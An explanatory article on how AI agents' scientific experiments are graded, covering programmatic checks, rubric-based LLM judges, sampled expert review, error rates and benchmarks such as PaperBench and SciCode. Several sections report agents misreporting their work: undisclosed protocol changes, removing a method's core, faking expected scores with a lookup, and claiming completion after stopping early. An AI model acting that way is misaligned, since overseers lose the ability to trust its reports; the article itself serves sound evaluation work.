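# Grading AI Agents' Scientific Experiments with Automated Judges and Sampled Expert Review

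## What has to be graded when an AI agent runs an experiment

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by repeatedly using software tools. The model writes a command, a computer runs it and returns the output, and the model chooses its next step. Such an agent can take a research question, write and run the code for an experiment, analyse the data and draft a paper with little human help. Grading the experiment means deciding whether the agent did it properly and how much to trust the result.

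Researchers used to check one another's work about as fast as they produced it, but agents can produce results faster than people can check them. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) assigned groups of coding agents to five areas of optimization theory and physical science and told them to keep making progress. Within weeks, the agents had written research notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs that the two researchers expect would take them months to review. Evaluators with this kind of backlog automate much of the checking and have experts review a sample of the work.

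### What the agent leaves behind

A submission is everything an agent hands in for one experiment: code, data, results and a written report. Its logs, code and intermediate outputs form the run record, which shows what the agent did. The report is the agent's own account of what it did, and it can be wrong. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Scientific reports can also differ from what happened, and the difference is usually harder to spot.

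### Five questions about one small experiment

In an invented example, a plant laboratory uses a small image classifier to sort photographs of leaves into healthy and diseased. The staff ask an agent whether label smoothing, a training technique that discourages overconfident predictions, would raise the classifier's accuracy. They tell the agent to train on 16,000 photographs, test on 4,000 others not used in training, and train each version (with and without the technique) five times from different random starting points. The agent hands in a training script, logs, a table of results and a two-page report. The report gives an average accuracy of 92.4% with label smoothing and 91.0% without, and recommends the technique for plant-disease classifiers in general.

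If the script finished without an error and ten trained models are on the disk, the experiment ran. That is useful to know, but it is only a small part of what has to be graded. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 30 runs in which agents tried to reproduce machine-learning research. It reported a robust execution rate of 93%, but only 13 of the 30 runs were free of shortcuts.

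The grader then has to check whether the reported numbers match the logs. The logs hold five test accuracies for each version, and the averages are 92.4 and 91.0. If the agent had dropped its worst run or entered a figure that isn't in any log, this check would reveal the discrepancy.

This submission's weakness is its method. According to the logs, the agent cut the training set from 16,000 photographs to 4,000 after the computer ran out of memory. Later it tried six strengths of label smoothing, measured each on the test photographs and kept the best, but it tried the plain version only once. The best of six scores on the same test photographs is partly luck, so the comparison favoured label smoothing. The agent left both decisions out of its report, and neither produced an error message.

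Yu and colleagues found that in six of their 30 runs the agent had changed the experimental protocol without disclosing it, and in five it had removed the core of the method. One agent could not get a text generator to work, so it substituted a simple exact-match lookup and matched the expected scores without training anything. The most common fault, in 16 runs, was stopping early while claiming to have finished. These counts come from the team's own auditing system, so they are a rough guide to frequency. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reported similar behavior in *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists*. Their agents, set to reproduce published quantum-computing results, sometimes declared success without comparing their result with the paper's, replaced the calculation with a less computationally demanding one, or shrank the problem without saying so.

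Graders must also judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. Even a clean comparison on one collection of leaves, with one small network, could not support advice about plant-disease classifiers in general. The smaller training set weakens the conclusion further. Label smoothing works partly by keeping a model from memorising its training examples, a danger that is greatest when examples are few, so a gain at 4,000 photographs might shrink or vanish at 16,000. Small scale can also reverse a conclusion. Yu and colleagues describe a case in which simple networks beat U-Net, an established design for analysing images, because the agent had run everything at a small scale. The code was correct, but the original paper had reached the opposite conclusion.

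The last thing to grade is whether the result matters. Machine-learning researchers have used label smoothing for years, so a gain of 1.4 points on one set of leaves would teach them almost nothing, though it might still be useful to the laboratory. A grader can't judge this from the agent's files alone, because the answer depends on what the field already knows and what the laboratory needs. Agents have recently fallen short on this criterion. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes "shadow evaluations", in which agents attempted the research questions of two unpublished papers and the researchers who wrote those papers graded the attempts. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but the researchers rejected both results.

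### Three graders and their usual order

A programmatic check is a repeatable test that ordinary code runs. In the leaf experiment, code can rerun the script, recompute the two averages and count the training photographs. The count would immediately reveal the missing 12,000, if someone had thought to write that check. An LLM judge is a language model that reads a submission and grades it, usually against a rubric, a written list of criteria. One criterion might be that the agent did not use test results to choose any setting. A model that reads the logs can notice the six attempts even though no one predicted how the agent would make that mistake. Expert review is grading by someone qualified in the field, who can also judge whether the finding is worth anything.

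Code, LLM judges and human experts each have weaknesses as graders. Code is cheap and gives the same answer every time, but it can reject a correct answer written in a form it doesn't expect. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published computations. A researcher then found several problems with the grading, including code that rejected 96.12 because the answer key had 96.124991. The score rose to 95% after the bugs were fixed and the agent was given a less restrictive set-up. LLM judges can handle that kind of variation, but their grades can change from one reading to the next, and someone has to compare them with human grades before trusting them. Experts supply those human grades, but they are slow and expensive, and there are never enough of them.

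Anthropic advises using code to grade wherever possible, a language model where code will not do, and people sparingly, as a check on the other two. For a batch of experiments, this usually means running programmatic checks on every submission and sending those that pass to the LLM judge. Cases are escalated to experts when the automated graders disagree or the judge is unsure. Experts also review a sample drawn from the whole batch, including submissions that the judge graded with full confidence, because escalation alone would miss the judge's confident mistakes and give evaluators no way to estimate how many there were.

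Du and colleagues built a system like this, in which a judge agent compares the figure an agent has reproduced with the published one, and experts review ambiguous or inconsistent cases. Experts also turned out to be needed because, in 18 of the 60 published studies, the paper, its released code and its results did not fully agree. One paper described a machine-learning model that considers a single feature at each step, but the released code considers all of them, so a reproduction that followed the text lost the advantage the paper reports. An automated grader would count this as the agent's failure, even though the error is in the material used to grade it. After the experts repaired what they could and dropped one study that could not be fixed, the best agent reproduced about 93% of the remaining 59.

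Some evaluations audit the judge with a second model instead of an expert. In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026), an LLM judge scores each run from 0 to 4, and a second model audits the scores by regrading 207 runs, about 11% of the total, spread across the range of scores. This is a reasonable test of whether the scores depend on the choice of judge, but a weak test of whether they are right. Both models work from the same automated analysis of the agent's code, so a mistake in that analysis affects both grades, and the models can agree on a score that a physicist would reject.

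### Two ways for a grader to be wrong

A grader that looks for faults can miss a real one or flag one that isn't there. Evaluators count these errors separately because they have different consequences. In an invented example, experts and an LLM judge both grade 200 submissions like the leaf experiment, and the experts' grades serve as the reference labels, which are treated as correct.

| | Judge flags a fault | Judge passes the work |
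|---|---|---|
| Experts find a fault (40 submissions) | 30 | 10 |
| Experts find the work sound (160 submissions) | 16 | 144 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases with a given property that the grader marks as having it. Here the property is a fault, and the judge catches 30 of 40 faulty cases, or 75%. Specificity is the share of cases without the property that the grader marks as lacking it, here 144 of 160, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound work that the judge flags, here 16 of 160, or 10%. It equals one minus the specificity.

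A single accuracy figure would hide most of this. The judge in the table agrees with the experts on 174 of 200 submissions, or 87%, but a judge that passed every submission would score 80% and catch no faults. Even with a false alarm rate of only 10%, about a third of the judge's flags (16 of 46) are on sound submissions, because sound submissions outnumber faulty ones.

Sensitivity and specificity also swap values if the evaluators ask the judge to recognise sound work instead of faults. With the same judge and the same verdicts, sensitivity becomes 144 of 160, or 90%, and specificity becomes 30 of 40, or 75%. Readers who see a sensitivity of 90% therefore need to know what the judge was looking for, since the number could mean that it catches 90% of faulty experiments or that it passes 90% of sound ones.

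The definitions apply equally to code, people and language models. One agent that Yu and colleagues audited computed correct results but saved them under names that the checking program did not expect. The program reported an error, which was a false alarm under these definitions.

### From fixed scores to open-ended work

For some time, evaluators avoided most of these difficulties by choosing tasks where a fixed formula could turn the agent's output into a score. MLE-Bench, for instance, tests agents on 75 data-science competitions and scores them by each competition's own metric. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, such scores are objective, repeatable and cheap. But they limit evaluation to tasks where a preset metric can measure success.

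*SciResearch-Eval* (2026), by Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, still uses this approach to grade agents that measure how a material conducts and stores heat. Each agent designs its own heating experiments, fits a simulator to the data, and gives a range for each property that it is 95% sure contains the true value. In some tasks the simulator omits some of the real physics, such as the effect of a glued joint inside the sample. The score is the width of the range plus 40 times the distance by which the range misses the true value, both measured on a logarithmic scale. Lower scores are better. If the true conductivity is 0.70, a range of 0.68 to 0.72 scores 0.025, a much wider range of 0.35 to 1.40 scores 0.60, and a narrow range that misses the true value, 1.15 to 1.25, scores 8.66.

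This formula penalizes false values for the material, which a check on the quality of the fit would miss because a flawed simulator can match the data closely and still produce them. When the simulator was missing physics, the ranges stated by seven of the nine models contained the true value 20% to 62% of the time at default settings. The figure was 94% for GPT-6 Astra and 99% for Claude Fable 5.2.

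Exact scoring was possible because the "real" sample was itself a simulation, so the researchers knew the right answers. New research has no such answer key. Even with known answers, the formula did not check whether an agent's written conclusions named the missing physics, so Weston and colleagues used two language models to judge that.

As agents took on longer, more open-ended tasks, more of the grading came to resemble that last step. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) covers more than 190 benchmark datasets and describes a shift from exam questions towards assessing the process of research and discovery. In PaperBench, an example of this later style, an LLM judge uses detailed rubrics to grade attempts to replicate machine-learning papers.

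An early warning about automated judges came from a chemistry paper, *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023). It introduced ChemCrow, an agent that combined OpenAI's GPT-4 with 18 chemistry tools, and compared it with GPT-4 alone on 14 tasks, such as planning the synthesis of a drug. Four expert chemists graded the answers, and so did a second copy of GPT-4, which was told to act as a teacher marking students' work.

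The chemists rated ChemCrow higher, especially on the harder tasks, but the model grader rated plain GPT-4 higher. GPT-4's answers were fluent and looked complete, but were often chemically wrong. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* gives the human accuracy scores as 9.24 out of 10 for ChemCrow and 4.79 for GPT-4. In the preprint, the chemists preferred ChemCrow on correctness, reasoning and completeness. In the journal version, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) rate the two systems as similar on reasoning, which makes sense because GPT-4 did the reasoning in both. They conclude that for scientific tasks LLM grading "for now, cannot replace expert human assessment".

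The study was small and did not compare the graders on quite equal terms. The chemists scored the correctness of the chemistry as a separate item. GPT-4 was told to grade whether the answer addressed the task and whether the overall thought process was right, and it had none of ChemCrow's tools to look things up. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 mistook polish for accuracy under these conditions, but much weaker evidence that a newer model with a better rubric and the means to check facts would do the same.

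*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes newer judges that gather missing evidence and carry out checks before giving a verdict, whereas older judges score a fixed packet of text. Some judges now use the same tools as the agent they evaluate. In one benchmark that *Work Agents* (2026) describes, the judge can run code to test the formulas in a spreadsheet. The same survey still treats expert judgment as the reference for open-ended professional work.

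## Checks that code or a repeat experiment can settle

Ordinary code can usually determine whether an experiment ran and whether its reported numbers match the files, and it can answer some questions about method. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) examines CrossAudit, an auditing system that runs such checks before a language model reads the submission. If a submission fails a code check, CrossAudit blocks it, whatever the language model concludes.

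### How the checks work

The evaluator reruns a submission on a clean machine that holds only the operating system, the software the submission lists and the submitted files. The agent's script runs from the beginning, and code compares the new output with the old. An agent's own workspace collects leftovers, such as a package it installed by hand or a saved result from an earlier attempt, and a script that depends on one of these will fail or produce a different number on the clean machine. PaperBench, the replication benchmark, reruns submissions this way before its judge grades them.

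In the leaf experiment, a rerun would train the ten networks again, and the new averages would probably not be exactly 92.4 and 91.0, because training involves chance. The evaluator therefore needs a tolerance. One option is a 95% prediction interval, the range in which one more run should fall 95% of the time. For normally distributed results, the interval from n earlier runs is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

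where s is the standard deviation of those runs and t comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With three runs, t is 4.30 and the interval reaches about five standard deviations either side of the mean. If three reruns of the label-smoothing version gave averages of 92.1, 92.4 and 92.7, the interval would run from 90.9 to 93.9. It would accept a report of 91.0, which is the score without label smoothing. Ten reruns with the same spread would narrow it to between 91.7 and 93.1, at more than three times the computing cost.

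Tracing numbers takes fewer resources, but the agent has to cooperate. CrossAudit requires it to annotate every number in its report with the source file and the exact text that contains the number. Code then opens the file, looks for that text and compares the number with it. A number fails if it has no annotation or if its annotation points to text that isn't there.

CrossAudit also tests units and formats. Each results file must follow a schema, which lists the fields and what each may contain, and each quantity must have a unit that matches the schema. Every input file must exist, and the agent must cite the exact version it used. If the agent reports that a calculation has converged, meaning that further steps no longer change the answer much, the recorded result must meet the agent's own threshold. These checks catch simple mistakes that can do serious damage. For example, an accuracy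 of 0.924 in a column of percentages would lower the average without causing an error message.

Checks on data start from the documentation, often a "data card" that gives each column's meaning, unit and permitted range. Code can check every row for a humidity above 100%, a negative mass, a duplicated record or the value −999, which some instruments write when a reading is missing. For the leaf photographs, it could also confirm that no picture appears in both the training set and the test set.

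### Reports that agree with their own files

Dong tested number tracing on 74 small programs that each calculate a scientific quantity. The programs were answers to problems in SciCode, a benchmark of research-level coding, and had passed its tests. Dong built a miniature submission around each program, with the inputs, a script to run the program, a log of the run, a results file and a one-paragraph report. Each submission also had a faulty counterpart.

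In 49 of the twins, the report contained an error, such as a value a thousand times too large, a reversed sign or two swapped digits, while another file still held the true figure. In the other 25, Dong wrote the same wrong value into the log, the results file and the report, as a thorough fabricator would. Number tracing caught all 49 inconsistent reports but none of the 25 fabrications, because it only compares files with one another.

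The model auditor, a language model that read each submission four times, flagged 23 of the 25 fabrications. It gave a sound reason for 21 of them, usually after working out the answer from the code. In one case it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. The other two flags were right only by luck, because they rested on faulty arithmetic. All these calculations were small enough to do by hand. No model could work out the accuracy of ten trained networks that way, so the result is weak evidence about larger experiments.

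The number-tracing check flagged none of the 74 sound submissions, while the auditor flagged 12. Four of those flags were mistaken, a false alarm rate of 5%. The other eight identified real errors in how Dong had built the submissions. In seven of these cases, according to the report, the program had run on the inputs in a certain file, but the test had supplied the inputs directly. An evaluator who had not read the flags would have counted all 12 as false alarms and put the rate at 16%.

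Language models did all the rating in these studies, so the finer counts (21 sound reasons, eight justified flags) depend on their judgment. The main counts are independent of that judgment because Dong planted the faults and knew where they were.

Code can catch a consistent fabrication by rerunning the program, since a rerun produces a new log that the agent has not touched. Dong's reruns caught 70 of the 74 faulty twins. The four they missed had true values close to zero, and the comparison rule was to blame. At its default settings, the standard Python function for this job accepts two numbers a and b if

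|a − b| ≤ 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁵ × |b|

If a program outputs 2 × 10⁻¹² and the report gives 2 × 10⁻⁹, the report is wrong by a factor of a thousand, but the check passes it because the difference is well under 10⁻⁸. Removing the fixed term would catch this error, but it would also make the check reject harmless rounding differences whenever the true answer is zero, as it was (apart from rounding) in two of Dong's four cases. The programmer therefore has to choose a tolerance that suits the quantity.

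The main weakness of the leaf experiment was choosing the best of six settings on the test photographs. Neither tracing nor rerunning would have exposed this, because the final script can repeat that choice and a rerun would give much the same averages.

### Faults in the data

Dong compared the same two kinds of checker on data, using tables about concrete, aircraft wings, a power plant and superconductors. Of the 280 samples, each with 120 rows and a data card, half were clean. Each of the others contained one of seven planted faults, with 20 samples per fault. The validator, a program that Dong wrote from the data cards before creating any samples, flagged 92 of the 140 faulty samples, and the model auditor flagged 65. Both caught 45, the validator alone caught 47 and the auditor alone caught 20, for a total of 112.

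The validator caught every instance of the four faults its rules described: impossible negative values, duplicated rows, readings replaced with −999, and measurements rounded to whole numbers. The auditor did worse on all four and found none of the duplicated rows. Finding duplicates among 120 rows means comparing more than 7,000 pairs, which is easy for code but hard for a language model that reads the table as text.

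The auditor was more useful when a column mixed two units or when two columns were swapped. The validator caught only 12 of these 40 samples, those where the fault broke one of its rules. The auditor flagged 20 of the 28 that the validator missed, 18 of them for the right reason. One row described a material whose three kinds of atom had radii spread over 135 picometres, but gave their average radius as 1.6, which the auditor flagged as impossible. Dong had converted that one value to ångströms, which are a hundred times larger than picometres. The validator missed the error because it had no rule relating the average radius to the spread.

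Neither checker found any of the 20 samples in which Dong had shuffled some values of the target, the column a model would learn to predict. Each shuffled value is plausible by itself and wrong only in relation to the rest of its row. A programmer could fit a model to the table and look for rows far from its predictions, but that statistical test would have its own false alarms.

The totals depend partly on which faults Dong chose. Four of the seven matched the validator's rules, which helped it reach 92, and data with mostly unit errors would have favoured the auditor. Results on the 140 clean samples also varied greatly between models. The main auditor flagged four, all with requests for fuller column descriptions, and the validator flagged none. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, flagged 67, and at least 48 of those flags included a false claim about the file, such as a wrong number of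 rows.

### When the check itself is wrong

If a programmatic check contains an error, it gives the same wrong verdict every time it runs. SciCode has many such errors. It divides each research problem into a chain of coding steps and compares the output of each step with a stored answer. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 65 test problems and found 263 defects. They dropped one problem because it had no unique answer. In the remaining 64, they found 192 defects that could make the tests reject a correct solution, affecting 58 problems.

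In the most common kind of defect, with 77 examples, the stored answer relied on a convention that the question didn't specify. One problem asks for a QR decomposition, which writes a matrix as the product of two others, Q and R. Reversing the signs of the last column of Q and the last diagonal entry of R leaves the product unchanged, so both versions are right, but the test accepted only one. Some stored answers were wrong, including one computed from a formula that had −2 instead of +2. Another test required agreement to about one part in 10¹⁵, which was so strict that correct programs failed because of rounding.

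One test of a simulation that uses random numbers passed only programs that drew the same random sequence as the reference solution. Hu and colleagues replaced it with a test that checks whether the simulated energy of a helium atom is within 0.05 hartree (a unit of energy) of the known value. By their count, only someone with specialist knowledge of the physics or mathematics could have recognised 150 of the 192 defects.

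The 12 models tested passed between 45% and 60% of the steps before the repairs and between 84% and 98% after them. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 58% to 98%. Its score on whole problems rose even more, from 23% to 92%, because a model has to pass every step of a problem to get credit for it. Seed 2.1 Pro had the best score on whole problems before the repairs but came sixth afterward, so the defects had lowered some models' scores more than others.

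Part of the gain comes from changes to the questions, because Hu and colleagues added the missing conventions. That seems fair, since a solver can only guess at a convention the question leaves out, but it means the two sets of scores come from slightly different questions. The team also did all the reviewing themselves, but they examined four models in detail and traced all 164 newly passed steps to a documented correction.

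Differences between software versions caused further false alarms. For each model, seven to nine of the 287 steps failed only because the code was incompatible with one version of the numerical libraries. Hu and colleagues now run each solution under two versions and accept it if it passes under either. Any sound submission may fail in the same way when it is rerun on a clean machine with newer libraries.

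The grading errors in CORE-Bench had other causes, which its developers describe in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post from December 2025. They report that a different scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 78%, and that corrections to the grading raised it to 95%. The developers read the model's answers to eight tasks that the code had marked wrong and graded all eight as correct. They removed a ninth task because it needed a dataset from a web address that no longer works.

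The developers ran each task three times and used the results to set a 95% prediction interval. When all three runs gave the same number, the standard deviation was zero and the interval shrank to a single point, so a difference in a late decimal place counted as an error. Other tasks were vague enough to allow more than one valid answer.

When the developers built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored about 20%, and grading errors were hard to spot among the many real failures. By the time Opus 4.5 reached 78%, grading errors accounted for most of the remaining failures. A good way to test a programmatic check is therefore to have someone read the work it rejects from the strongest available agent.

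Reading the failures will not reveal bad work that the check passes, so someone has to read a sample of the passes too. All eight changes to CORE-Bench turned failures into passes, and only eight of the defects in SciCode made a test too lenient. But the CORE-Bench developers mention that TauBench, another agent benchmark, counted empty responses as successes.

### Laboratory experiments

Repeating a computational experiment takes computer time, whereas repeating a laboratory experiment can take weeks and use up material. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts biomedicine, where a test is slow and expensive and often settles only part of the question, with mathematics, where checking a candidate solution can cost almost nothing. In an Anthropic project described in 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」* (2026), Claude generated 318,000 protein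 designs in 64 hours. After screening, 211 of them went to a wet lab, where people or machines work with physical samples, and 17 met the standard for binding to their target.

Graders can avoid repeating an experiment by comparing the agent's answer with a decision that a real laboratory has already made. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) do this in *LabBench*, with 20 tasks from drug discovery and genomics records. Their company, Gamow Labs, gives the agent the evidence available when the laboratory had to decide, but withholds the decision. The agent must commit to a next step, and its answer is scored on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on the laboratory's choice. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each passed about 41% of the criteria. None of the five agents passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

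A laboratory's recorded decision is not necessarily the right one. The laboratory might have chosen an experiment because it already had the reagents, and another choice might have been just as good. LabBench has 406 criteria, including 182 that no agent passed, which could mean that the agents were weak or that some criteria were unreasonable. To test this, Reilly and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a one-sentence hint for each of five central decisions that every agent had got wrong, and it then got all five right.

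One of those tasks concerned a compound that kills cells and also activates a signalling pathway. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to test whether the pathway causes the deaths, but ranked it second. The hint was to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a mere correlate, and with it GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20. This is good evidence that an agent can meet the criterion, but weaker evidence that the laboratory made the best choice, because the hint supplies the principle behind that choice. Reilly and colleagues also ran each hinted task only once.

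Biologists verified every LabBench task, which is a check on the questions and the answer key, but the announcement doesn't describe any expert review of the agents' grades.

Singhal's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* presents a larger benchmark, which the laboratory-software company Benchling built from thousands of real experiments to test whether models can troubleshoot procedures as experts do. With that many experiments, one odd decision matters less, but a bad habit shared by many laboratories could still end up in the answer key.

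Instrument readings and images depend less on anyone's judgment about what to do next. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. The data include photographs of bacterial colonies, microscope images and gels, which separate pieces of DNA into visible bands. According to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points, compared with 43.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

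In one task, GPT-6 Astra's count of the colonies on a plate was about 12% above the reference value. It had missed some colonies and counted some empty spots as colonies, so its errors partly cancelled out. Checking only the total would understate how badly it misread the image. In another task, it correctly told two band patterns apart but matched them to the wrong samples and picked the wrong colony.

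OpenAI and Ligo, a company that designs enzymes, compiled the tasks from real experiments. DeepTech's article describes no other human contribution to the grading, such as experts regrading the agents' answers.

The most direct check is to run the experiment. AI Scientists' Last Exam, or AISLE, connected seven language models to automated laboratories at two sites. In a typical task, the model proposes a recipe for a liquid of a given colour, a machine mixes it, and a sensor measures how close its colour is to the target. The model then gets the measurement and tries again, usually for up to 12 rounds. The two sites ran 4,079 experiments in 46,626 minutes of machine time. Measurements replaced expert opinion, and neither DeepTech nor 机器之心 mentions experts regrading the outcomes.

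Simulation was a poor substitute for real experiments. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 out of 100 when it optimised recipes in a simulated laboratory, but only 16.46 in the real ones. Real results can also depend on where the test takes place. On four-ingredient recipes, three of 54 runs in Sydney met the standard, compared with 15 on the corresponding task in Singapore. Each site used its own equipment, which may explain some of the difference.

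Equipment can also change during an experiment. The AISLE team secretly introduced an error into the machines' measurement of liquids, and the models got back to the target in 12 of the 20 affected runs. In one run, Claude repeated an old recipe, got a clearly different result and concluded that the system had changed. Evaluators can likewise test a known recipe before they trust a new measurement. Otherwise, they may not be able to tell whether a repeat failed because of a bad plan, a handling mistake or a faulty machine.

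A control run alongside the new experiment provides similar protection. In OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab*, GPT-5 proposed ways to improve a standard reaction for inserting a gene into bacteria. Human scientists tested its proposals in batches of eight to ten and compared the number of successful colonies with that from the standard method. If the bacteria are unusually healthy one day, both counts should rise, but their ratio should stay roughly the same.

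Chance limits what one repeat can settle. If a reaction produces 100 colonies on average, random variation will typically move the count by about ten in either direction. A repeat that gives 90 colonies is therefore no reason to reject an agent's report of 100, and confirming a claimed 10% improvement would take many plates.

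## How an LLM judge grades a submission against a rubric

Programmatic checks usually can't tell whether a program implements the method a paper describes in prose. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI released in April 2025, leaves that to an LLM judge. It had agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, without access to the original code. Each agent submitted its code and a script for regenerating the results. The evaluators ran the script on a clean machine, and the judge then graded the files. The models in the study are now old, but PaperBench is a good worked example because the team published the judge's prompts, its costs and a test of its accuracy.

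### The rubric tree

According to *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026), comparing a paper directly with a code repository is prone to hallucination. A rubric gives the judge narrower things to check. In PaperBench, each paper's rubric is a tree. The top item states that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. It is divided into the separate contributions, then the parts of each one, and so on down to items that an expert who knows the paper could check in less than 15 minutes. The judge grades these lowest items, called leaf nodes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 leaf nodes, with between 69 and 1,963 per paper.

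For a code development criterion, the judge checks whether the source code correctly implements what the criterion describes. One such criterion requires a network to sort rewards into 32 bins by rescaling each reward to between 0 and 1, multiplying by 32 and rounding down. For an execution criterion, the judge checks whether the script did what was required when it ran, such as evaluating a method on every dataset in a table. For a result match criterion, the judge checks whether the output agrees with a finding in the paper, for instance that removing one term from a forecasting method lowers its scores.

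Replication means matching the results, so result match criteria would be enough in principle, but on their own they would give no credit to an agent whose code was correct except for one crash. Using only code development criteria could give credit to incorrect code, because a reader often can't tell whether code is correct without running it.

The judge gives each criterion a 1 or a 0. Every item in the tree also has a weight, which the rubric's writers set according to its importance relative to its neighbours. The score of a parent is the weighted average of its children's scores,

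parent score = Σ (weight × child's score) / Σ weights

and the same calculation continues up to the top. Suppose that a journal had published the plant laboratory's label-smoothing experiment and a second agent tried to replicate it. A small rubric might look like this:

| Branch and its weight | Criterion | Kind | Weight within branch | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods, 3 | Code keeps training and test photographs apart | Code development | 1 | 1 |
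| | Code implements label smoothing correctly | Code development | 2 | 1 |
| | Code trains on all 16,000 photographs | Code development | 1 | 0 |
| Runs, 2 | Script trains five networks with label smoothing | Execution | 1 | 1 |
| | Script trains five networks without it | Execution | 1 | 1 |
| Result, 5 | Average accuracy is higher with label smoothing | Result match | 1 | 0 |

The methods branch scores (1 + 2 + 0)/4, or 0.75. The runs branch scores 1, and the result branch scores 0. The submission therefore scores (3 × 0.75 + 2 × 1 + 5 × 0)/10, or 42.5%, although it meets four of the six criteria.

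The weights also determine how much a grading mistake changes the score, so counting a judge's mistakes doesn't show how far off its final scores are. A mistake about the separation of the photographs moves the score by 7.5 points, while a mistake about the result moves it by 50.

For each PaperBench rubric, two engineers wrote a draft, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's original authors corrected it. Each rubric took several weeks and many tens of hours of work. The weights are a matter of opinion, and Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other rubrics would be just as valid.

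### What the judge reads and writes

The judge grades each criterion in a separate round. Each prompt contains the full text of the paper, clarifications from its authors, the criterion, and files from the submission. Starace and colleagues say in their main text that the prompt also includes the full rubric, but the prompt they print includes only the criteria that come before and above the one being graded.

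The files the judge gets depend on the kind of criterion. For code development, it gets the documentation, the source code and the agent's script. For execution, it also gets the log from the clean-machine run. For a result match, it gets the documentation, the script, the log and any files the run created or changed, but not the source code. A program that just printed the published figure might therefore pass a result match criterion, and the rubric relies on its code development criteria to penalise this.

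Large submissions don't fit in one prompt. A filter first removes files that are unlikely to matter, such as installed software libraries. The judge model receives all the remaining files if they fit in its context window (the amount of text it can process at once) with 10,000 tokens (word fragments) to spare. Otherwise, it ranks a list of the file names by relevance to the criterion, then receives the contents of the top ten files, or fewer if they reach the size limit first.

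Ranking files by name takes little compute, but it can leave out a file the judge needs. If an agent put a crucial function in a file called "old_utils", the file might not rank in the top ten. The judge would then probably fail the criterion, because it is instructed to treat the supplied files as complete and anything missing as a failure. For result match criteria, the filter admits only text files, so a result that the script saved only as an image would not reach the judge.

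The judge describes what a correct solution would look like, compares that description with the submitted files, and gives a score of 0 or 1 with reasons. Another model, GPT-4o, extracts the score and a short explanation from the judge's answer. Grading one submission this way takes about 50 million tokens of input and 2 million of output. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, that cost about $66 at the time.

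### Testing the judge on five papers

To find out how often the judge was right, Starace and colleagues built JudgeEval, a set of partial replications of five papers, some based on the original authors' code and others written from scratch. They graded every criterion by hand and used those grades as reference labels.

They report the judge's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that are correct. Recall, another name for sensitivity, is the share of truly satisfied criteria that the judge passes. F1 is their harmonic mean:

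F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose human graders find that a submission satisfies 40 of 100 criteria. The judge passes 42 criteria, including 34 of those 40. Its precision is 34/42 (81%), its recall is 34/40 (85%), and its F1 is 0.83. F1 is low if either rate is low, so a judge can't get a good score by being extremely strict or lenient.

On JudgeEval, o3-mini scored 0.83 and the larger model o1 scored 0.84, but o1 cost $830 per paper. The table gives the results for four of the five models tested, with a random guesser for comparison.

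| Judge model | Cost per paper | F1, all criteria | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | $0 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o mini | $8 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

All the stronger judges did best on result match criteria and worst on code development. This makes sense, since comparing an output with a published finding is easier than checking from the source code whether an algorithm is right. But only 566 of PaperBench's 8,316 criteria (7%) are result matches, while 44% concern code development. A cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, skips the rerun and costs about $10 per paper to grade. It uses only code development criteria, on which o3-mini's F1 was 0.72.

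Five papers are enough to show that GPT-4o mini was a poor judge and that o3-mini was much better. They are too few to rank o3-mini against o1, and Starace and colleagues say the difference between those two on code development and execution may be noise. There are many hand-graded criteria, but those from the same replication are not independent. If the judge misunderstands one important file, it may get dozens of related criteria wrong, so the evidence is closer to five observations than to hundreds.

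An F1 score also may not carry over to other submissions, because F1 depends on how many criteria the work satisfies. In the example above, the judge wrongly passed 8 of the 60 unsatisfied criteria, or 13%. Suppose it kept the same error rates on a weak submission that satisfied only 20 of 1,000 criteria. It would correctly pass 17 and wrongly pass about 131, and its F1 would fall from 0.83 to 0.20.

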